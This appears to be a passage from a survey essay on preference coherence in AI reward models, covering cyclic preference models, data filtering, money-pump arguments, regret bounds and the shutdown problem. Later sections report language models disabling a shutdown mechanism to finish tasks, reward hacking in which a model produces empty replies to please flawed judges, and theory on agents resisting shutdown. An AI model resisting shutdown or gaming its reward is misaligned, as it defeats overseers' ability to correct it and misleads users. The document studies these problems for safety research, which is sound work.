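If each answer gets two numbers, we can picture the answers as points on a clock face, where each answer beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it. Answers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock then form a cycle, because 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12. Answers that all lie within half the clock face form an ordinary ranking.

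The clock has no room for a fourth answer that beats all three members of this cycle, because they don't fit within half a turn of any point. Huang and colleagues proved that longer lists of numbers allow such an answer for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there are cycles for which it is impossible. This is a serious gap, since an answer that is clearly better than several flawed ones should be easy to represent. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward:

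$$s(i,j) = r_i - r_j + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

An answer with a high enough reward beats every other answer, regardless of any cycles among the others. This split between rewards and cycles resembles HodgeRank's, except that the network learns both parts and can apply them to new answers.

The measured gains are small on ordinary data. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model prefers better answers, Huang and colleagues highlight a 1.23% improvement over earlier kinds of model, with all the models built on a small language model, Gemma-2B-it. Larger gains are easy to get on data built to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* created such data by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. A single score can match at most two of the three preferences in each of these cycles, so a model that can represent cycles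 starts with an advantage.

A preference model with cycles has no single best answer to train towards, so Nash learning from human feedback chooses at random among the answers in the cycle. Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, named after a type of game in which one player moves first. A "leader" gives an answer, and a "follower" sees it and tries to produce one that people would prefer. The same network can play both parts, and is told to improve the previous answer when it acts as the follower.

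Suppose again that three equally large groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, and a user from the first group keeps asking until she gets A. With Nash learning, each try is an independent random choice, so she gets A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. The Stackelberg follower moves around the cycle by replying to each answer with the one that beats it, so she gets A within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. If one group is larger than the others, the leader starts with that group's favourite.

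Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods on a language model with half a billion parameters, using the five attribute models as judges. The table shows how often the judges preferred each trained model's answers:

| Trained model | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 59% | – | 39% |
| Nash learning | 72% | 61% | – |
| Stackelberg leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
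| Stackelberg follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

The leader is about as good as the Nash model, so the advantage comes from the second attempt, which requires generating one more answer. To test whether extra attempts also help the other methods, Pásztor and colleagues gave every model five tries and kept the best for each attribute. Against a starting model that also had five tries, the Stackelberg model's rate rose from 73.8% to 76.5%, while the Nash model's fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. The RLHF model's fell from 59.4% to 33.8% because it always gave the same reply, an apology for being unable to discuss politics.

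These comparisons favour the methods that train directly on the judges' votes, since RLHF instead maximised the average of the five scores. The same models judged replies in training and in the evaluation, and no people took part. Representing cycles also does not prevent a chatbot from exploiting a flawed judge. In one run with a larger model, Stackelberg learning produced short, empty replies that asked for more details, because the judges of verbosity and complexity preferred them.

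Pásztor and colleagues also trained a larger model, with eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to approximate human preferences, the leader won 35% of comparisons and the follower 45%, after correcting for length. A version trained from the same starting point with DPO won 33%. But the follower's accuracy in obeying precise instructions was only 62%, compared with 72% for the leader and 75% for the DPO version. A developer of a coding assistant, for example, might not accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for answers that are preferred more often.

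### Filtering the data

The alternative is to keep the plain Bradley–Terry model and improve the comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of answers from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. In the first stage, people checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled more of it, using the human judgments as examples. A reward model trained on these labels then helped screen the rest. Pairs could stay without a new label if the recorded preference matched the reward model's ranking, and language models judged the others again.

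The resulting eight-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 points across seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model Liu and colleagues tested, which has 70 billion parameters. They also compared several existing reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. Every version with a modified loss function had a lower average score than the best plain one. Cleaning the data brought a much larger improvement on these benchmarks than the cyclic models have shown, although the cyclic models were tested differently.

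In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on a model trained on a small initial set, while about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough to beat the previous best. In a smaller experiment, human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Annotators improved the score by 3.2 points when they had guidelines, search engines and other tools, but by only 0.4 when they saw just the conversation and the two answers.

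This filtering is a rough kind of repair, because it deletes or reverses judgments that conflict with a coherent set of scores. It doesn't minimize the number of judgments changed, but it can find mistakes that a minimum repair would miss. When each prompt has only one pair, there are no cycles to break, so a minimum repair changes nothing. A reward model can still flag a single judgment as suspicious, based on what it has learned from other prompts.

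It can also flag a sincere judgment from someone with unusual tastes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences. When they reversed the discarded pairs that their checks had marked as backwards and added them back, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were mistakes. But they did not check this pool thoroughly, and the benchmarks can't show which labels were mistakes and which were sincere minority preferences. They usually count one answer in each pair as correct, so a filter that removed every dissenting rater could still score well.

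## Whether approximate coherence is enough for safety

A reward model's scores are always coherent, but a chatbot trained on them can do things nobody wants. Its safety depends on whether it can be exploited, whether it pursues what people want, and whether people can correct it when it doesn't. Coherence helps mainly against exploitation. It does little to make a system pursue the right goal, and some researchers think a system would be easier to correct if its preferences had gaps.

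### Exploiting a cycle

Someone with cyclic preferences may pay to end up where she started. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. Suppose she has a cup with one lump, and a trader offers her three lumps for it, then two lumps for the three, and finally one lump for the two plus a penny. She prefers each swap to keeping what she has, but ends up with her original cup and a penny less.

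She can avoid this if she knows which offers are coming. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump minus a penny, which she likes less than three lumps. She therefore stops after the first swap and pays nothing.

In Gustafsson's version, the trader exploits her despite her foresight by asking for the penny at the start. If she pays, she keeps her one-lump cup and the trader leaves. If she refuses, he offers to swap her cup for one with two lumps, and if she refuses that too, for one with three. She would accept three lumps at the last offer. Knowing this, she would accept two lumps at the second. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with two lumps, and she prefers one lump even at the cost of a penny. So she pays, although she could have kept her cup for free by refusing all three offers.

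The argument assumes that at each point she considers only what she can still get. Someone who could commit to refusing every offer would keep her penny, though Gustafsson argues that this solution has problems too.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI safety have concluded that a sufficiently capable system will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. They often cite "coherence theorems" as support. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, and it does not concern exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern choices that leave someone needlessly worse off, but it assumes two of the axioms, completeness and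 transitivity.

Completeness is the axiom in dispute. It requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, violates it if he would still be just as torn when offered a slightly better army post. A trader might try to exploit this by offering to swap the better post for staying at home, and then staying at home for the ordinary post. Neither swap goes against the student's preferences, but if he accepts both, he ends up with a post he likes less than the one he gave up.

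He doesn't have to make the second swap, however. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. A student who follows it stays at home after the first swap. If he knows which offers are coming and his strict preferences are transitive, the policy protects him from every pump of this kind without making him act against a preference. But he has to remember what he turned down. The policy also makes him behave, after the first swap, as if he preferred home to the ordinary post, so it may not differ much from filling the gap.

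Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. Thornley concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced systems to maximise expected utility. This conclusion concerns gaps, and an agent with cyclic preferences, like the coffee drinker, still loses money.

Even a system with a real preference cycle may never lose anything because of it. A loss requires a trader who knows about the cycle, controls the goods involved, and wants to exploit it. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet cycles, and many still do well in competitive markets. People also lose money to fraud, threats and better-informed traders, which coherent preferences don't prevent. A developer with limited time might therefore reduce exploitation more by improving a system's ability to detect lies than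 by removing its last few cycles.

We also couldn't predict much about what a system will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility, unless we knew something about its utility function. The coffee drinker's swaps fit a utility function that gives a high value to three lumps at noon, two lumps at five past and one lump at ten past. We can fit a utility function to any behaviour if we describe outcomes in enough detail.

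### What a little incoherence costs

For beliefs, exact results relate the possible loss to the degree of incoherence. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide the loss that a gambler can force on an incoherent bookmaker by the money that one of them puts at risk. The result is a rate of loss if the money is the bookmaker's and a rate of profit if it is the gambler's.

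Suppose a bookmaker gives three candidates, exactly one of whom will win, chances of 60%, 70% and 20%, which add up to 150%. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the first candidate wins, and 70 and 20 cents for tickets on the others. A gambler who sells him all three collects \$1.50 and pays out \$1, so the bookmaker loses 50 cents, a third of what he spent.

She can earn a better return on her own money by selling only the first two tickets. She collects \$1.30 and pays out at most \$1, a profit of at least 30 cents. To cover the \$2 that the tickets promise, she has to put up 70 cents, so her rate of profit is at least 3/7, or 43%. If the bookmaker had given each candidate a 50% chance, the total would still be 150%, but her best rate would be 1/3. Both sets of numbers come from *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), by the same three statisticians.

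The relation is even simpler if no bet has a stake of more than a dollar. The largest loss, in dollars, that a gambler can guarantee to inflict on someone then equals the smallest total change to that person's stated probabilities that would make them coherent (De Bona and Staffel 2021, *Updating Incoherent Credences*). For example, the host who put a 70% chance on each of three predictions about her guests could lose ten cents for certain, and lowering one of her probabilities to 60% would make them coherent.

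De Bona and Staffel use this measure to evaluate how people learn. The usual rule for updating beliefs on new evidence applies only to coherent beliefs, so they recommend that an incoherent person choose updates that don't increase her possible sure loss. A system that keeps learning could in principle do the same, and so keep its incoherence from growing without first removing it.

A similar bound holds for trades. Suppose the most a system will pay for any swap is the difference between the two options' values under some utility function, plus an error of at most $e$. Around a cycle of $m$ swaps, the differences add up to zero, so the system loses at most $me$. If $e$ is one cent and the cycle has three swaps, the loss is at most three cents. But a trader can repeat the cycle, so the total loss is bounded only if the number of trades is bounded. The money pump index measures such losses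 in real purchases.

Calculating the possible loss can be intractable, since even deciding whether it is zero is the NP-complete problem of probabilistic satisfiability. Exploiters face the same difficulty, but they need to find only one set of bets that works, while a guarantee against exploitation requires ruling out every such set.

An agent with a small guaranteed loss can also make terrible decisions. Someone who is 99% sure that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and 1% sure that it isn't, has coherent beliefs, so nobody can construct bets that she is certain to lose. But she may still eat the mushroom. For this reason, *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of the guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action, and proposes measures of accuracy instead.

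### From errors in the utility function to bad choices

Regret is the value lost by acting on a learned utility function instead of the true one. Let $u(x)$ be the true utility of option $x$ and $\hat u(x)$ its learned utility. The best option is $x^*$, and the system picks $\hat x$, the option with the highest learned utility. The regret is then

$$u(x^*) - u(\hat x) = [u(x^*) - \hat u(x^*)] + [\hat u(x^*) - \hat u(\hat x)] + [\hat u(\hat x) - u(\hat x)].$$

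The middle bracket is never positive, because the system chose the option with the highest learned utility. If the learned utility is within $e$ of the true one on every option, each of the other brackets is at most $e$, so the regret is at most $2e$. The regret can equal $2e$. For example, if two options have true utilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and $e$ is 0.1, both can have a learned utility of 0.8, and the system may pick the worse one, for a regret of 0.2.

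Developers can't check every possible answer, so at best they know the average error on their data. Suppose option $x$ makes up a share $d(x)$ of the data, and the average error there is $e$. A policy $\pi$ picks each option with probability $\pi(x)$, and we assume that this is never more than $C$ times the option's share of the data. Then the average error on the options it picks is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,|\hat u(x)-u(x)| \;\le\; C\sum_x d(x)\,|\hat u(x)-u(x)| = Ce.$$

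If this holds for both the best policy and the chosen one, and the chosen one scores at least as well on the learned utility, the same three brackets show that the regret is at most $2Ce$. With an average error of $e = 0.01$ and $C = 10$, the regret is at most 0.2.

Without a limit like $C$, a low average error doesn't guarantee that the system chooses well. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and one answer in a million in the training data is worthless, but the learned function gives it a utility of 1. The learned function is perfectly coherent, and if it is right about every other answer, its average error is one millionth. But if every other answer is worth less than 1, the system picks the worthless one every time. Requiring a smaller average error doesn't help, because the worthless answer could be even rarer.

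In practice $C$ can be enormous. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites a training run in which the trained chatbot was, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely as the original to give its answers. If the data came from the original chatbot, the average error would have to be below one trillionth to keep the bound under 0.1.

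A developer can keep $C$ small by drawing $n$ answers from the original chatbot and returning the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the $n$ draws, so its probability rises at most $n$-fold. Compared with picking the truly best of the same $n$ answers, the regret is at most $2n$ times the average error. For 16 answers and an average error of 0.01, this bound is 0.32.

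Another approach is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. If the learned utility never exceeds the true one, the third bracket can't be positive, so only errors about the best policy matter. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar decomposition for chatbots. The data then have to cover good answers but not every answer the system might choose. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), theorists have gradually weakened their assumptions in this way, from data that cover all policies to data that cover a single good one.

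Developers usually keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak, and proposed the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the ratio itself. If training raises the probability of an answer from one in 100 million to 1%, the answer adds about 0.14 to the first penalty and about 10,000 to the second. Their method, which changes one line of direct preference optimisation, guarantees that with enough data the trained chatbot performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

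The $\chi^2$ divergence also gives a guarantee when developers know only how closely scores track true rewards on the original chatbot's answers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes a correlation $r$ between them. With both measured in standard deviations, the bound is

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

To see why, we can write the score as $r$ times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most the error can add to the score when the policy moves this far from the original.

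We can apply this to picking the highest-scoring of several answers. For a correlation of 0.9 and scores that follow a bell curve, the guarantees are:

| Answers drawn | Average gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | None |

The bound covers the worst case, so the true reward may rise much more than this. But drawing more than about ten answers weakens the guarantee, even though the score keeps rising.

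The outcome to avoid is reward hacking, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes as a policy earning less true reward than the original policy after being trained on a score correlated with the true reward. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies*, cars learned to stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do.

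Benchmark tests of reward models can easily miss such errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks contain fixed pairs of answers, while training applies the reward model only to answers produced by the current version of the chatbot. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models and found that their accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much chatbots improved when trained with them. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted this improvement much better.

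### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

The regret bounds take the error in the learned utility as given. When the learner infers what someone wants from her behaviour, that error depends on what the learner assumes about how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the learner has to make some assumption of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large an error a slightly wrong assumption can cause.

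One theorem shows that people with opposite goals can behave almost identically in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, including the usual formula for noisy choice. Under that formula, someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee has a 50.025% chance of choosing tea, and someone who values it 0.001 less has a 49.975% chance. An arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

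This matters little for a single cup, because she loses only 0.001 if the learner gets her preference wrong. Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between reward functions ignores their scale, so a reversed preference counts as a complete error even if she hardly cares. The ranking matters more if a system makes the same choice for her a million times.

A wrong assumption about patience can cause larger errors. A discount factor of 0.99 means that a reward one step later counts 99% as much as a reward now. Suppose we give each place $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and add $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted additions along any route sum to a constant that depends only on where she started, so they don't change her behaviour. A learner that uses 0.99 therefore treats the two reward functions as equivalent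 and may return either.

If her discount factor is really 0.98, the additions no longer cancel. Each arrival at $s'$ gives her a bonus of $(0.99 - 0.98)\,\Phi(s')$, which is 10 if $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000. The learner might infer that she badly wants to visit a place she has no interest in. Because $\Phi$ can be as large as we like, any difference between the assumed and actual discount factors, however small, can produce a large bonus. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred and true rewards can then be almost unrelated, and that arbitrarily small errors about where each action leads can have the same effect.

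Some errors are harmless, such as misjudging how reliably a person picks the better option. Under the formula for noisy choice, a learner that makes this error still recovers the right ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting which reward functions the learner may consider, for example by excluding huge values of $\Phi$. This works only if the allowed functions include the person's true reward function, which observing more behaviour of the same kind can't confirm. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence, such as direct comparisons.

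### Coherent values that nobody chose

An AI system can also have coherent preferences of its own that nobody intended. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) elicited language models' preferences and fitted utility functions to them. It concluded that the models have coherent value systems that emerge during training and do more than repeat biases from training. It then examined these values, including the models' political leanings, the rates at which they trade one good against another, and their attitudes to power and being corrected.

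Tests for preference cycles do not detect unwanted values, because a system that consistently prefers bad outcomes passes them all. If anything, greater coherence makes such values more worrying, since the system's choices are less likely to undo each other's effects.

It is less clear how well these utility functions describe stable goals, since a model's choices can change with the role or the options it is given. A utility function fitted to averages can also hide preference cycles, as Birnbaum pointed out for people. A model's answers to hypothetical questions may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with real tools. If newer models keep becoming more consistent, it will be less doubtful that they have coherent values, and checking what those values are will become more important.

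Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly, which they call utility control. Developers would need to know which utilities to aim for, so they would still face all the difficulties of learning them from people.

### Keeping a system correctable

If a system may have learned the wrong values, people need to be able to stop and change it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models learned partway through a series of tasks that they were about to be shut down. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over user messages.

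Uncertainty about what people want gives a system a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first and its owner always decides correctly, the average is 6. Even if she decides wrongly 30% of the time, asking is worth 3. The robot does better by not asking only if she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

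A more confident robot has less reason to ask its owner. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9, and asking is worse whenever the owner errs more than 5% of the time. Repairing preference data can therefore make a system less correctable. Given the ten judgments about five answers, B had a 53% chance of coming first, but a learner that kept only one minimum repair would treat some answer as certainly the best and would have no reason to check.

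Forcing people to choose between incomparable options has a similar effect. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to do this will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. If the robot interprets the inconsistency as poor judgment, it has less reason to let her decide. Recording "no preference" as a separate answer avoids this problem.

Uncertainty does not always make a robot accept shutdown, even when its owner is rational and the robot shares her interests. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot may avoid shutdown when each of them knows things that the other doesn't. If the robot has a good reason to act but its owner can't see that reason, asking her risks a refusal that both would regret. Some measures that seem likely to help, such as giving them more information, can make the robot defer less.

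Another approach is to build systems that have no preference about when they are shut down. Benavoli and colleagues report Thornley's proof that a system that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Any system discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. If its preferences are complete, it can avoid both only by being exactly indifferent, and a slight improvement to either outcome would end that indifference, whereas a gap in its preferences would survive such an improvement.

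*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train agents with such gaps, intended to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In a small grid world, the agents collect coins and can press buttons that delay their shutdown. The reward for a run shrinks if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which encourages it to choose each length equally often. The trained agents came close to doing so, and for each length they collected nearly as many coins as possible. This setting is very different from that of a language model with internet access, but the result shows that training can produce this kind of neutrality without making an agent useless.

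John Wentworth and David Lorell object in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. In their example, two friends order pizza together and change their order only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy best and the other likes it least, so the pair never swaps mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. If each gave up a veto with a suitable probability, they would get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, an outcome both prefer.

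The same method could undo neutrality about shutdown. Suppose an agent prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but has no preference between either of these and some long run. It could randomly adopt a preference for the long run over the one-coin run, and for the two-coin run over the long run. With the right probabilities, it would get two coins more often without changing how often it gets a long run. But it would then sometimes prefer a longer run to a shorter one, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

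Wentworth and Lorell present this as an outline rather than a rigorous proof. It assumes that the friends judge each swap on its own but plan ahead when they make their agreement. If they knew that a swap from anchovy to pepperoni would follow, they could accept anchovy in place of mushroom without changing their preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems about agents with gaps in their preferences, and argues that these gaps do not lead agents to choose strategies that are worse by their own preferences.

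Even if that is right, training could still make an agent's incomplete preferences complete, because developers reward performance and agents with complete preferences might perform slightly better. A neutral agent might also create another agent that isn't neutral. It would have no reason to sacrifice anything to hide the new agent from its developers, so they should find this easier to catch. We can't learn from small grid worlds how often either problem would arise in a capable system.

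### Strict coherence for a few comparisons

Even perfectly coherent humans and AI systems may need an impractical amount of communication to agree on what the systems should do. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agents, human or artificial, who exchange messages about a set of tasks until they probably agree closely on all of them. They can always succeed, but for agents with limited computing power, the resources required can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of the task space. The paper also proves that if there are exponentially many distinct tasks or agents, every method of reaching agreement requires an exponential amount of communication.

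If people's opinion of each of the million flats in the earlier example were independent of the rest, a system would need at least a million messages to learn them all. Twenty numbers would be enough if each of the twenty features, such as a balcony, added its own fixed amount to a flat's value. The lower bound therefore matters most when values have little structure to exploit. Developers may not know whether values have such structure, since even testing whether purchases are consistent with separable preferences is NP-complete.

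Designers could limit the work by enforcing strict coherence only on a small set of safety-critical comparisons, such as whether to obey an order to stop or whether to ask before deleting records, and accepting approximate coherence elsewhere. Twenty safety-critical options give 190 pairwise comparisons, so asking people about each pair five times takes 950 answers. A computer can then find an exact minimum repair in a fraction of a second. People could also check the resulting ranking by eye, which matters because a coherent ranking can still be wrong.

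Cycles could still run through options outside the set. To prevent this, a developer can sort all options into levels and have the system prefer any option on a higher level to any option on a lower one. No chain of preferences then leads from a lower level to a higher one, so every cycle stays within a single level. An exact repair of the top level remains valid even if the system handles the lower levels only approximately.

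Benavoli and colleagues propose a priority of this kind for shutdown. When the owner tells the robot to stop, obeying comes before any other goal. Otherwise, the robot ranks options by how well they serve her. An ordinary utility function with a finite penalty can't guarantee obedience. If the penalty for evading shutdown is 1,000 points, the robot will evade shutdown for a task worth 1,001.

Absolute priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Lowering the chance of disobedience from one in a billion to one in two billion would outrank any amount of useful work, so the robot might spend all its time checking its off switch. The developer could tell it to ignore small differences in risk, but such a rule can create cycles, as it did for Tversky's employer. A fixed limit that sorts every option into acceptable or unacceptable avoids cycles, but it treats options just on either side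 of the limit very differently.

The system also has to recognise which choices are safety-critical. If it doesn't detect that a routine software update will disable its off switch, it will compare the update with other tasks as usual, and the priority on obeying shutdown will have no effect.
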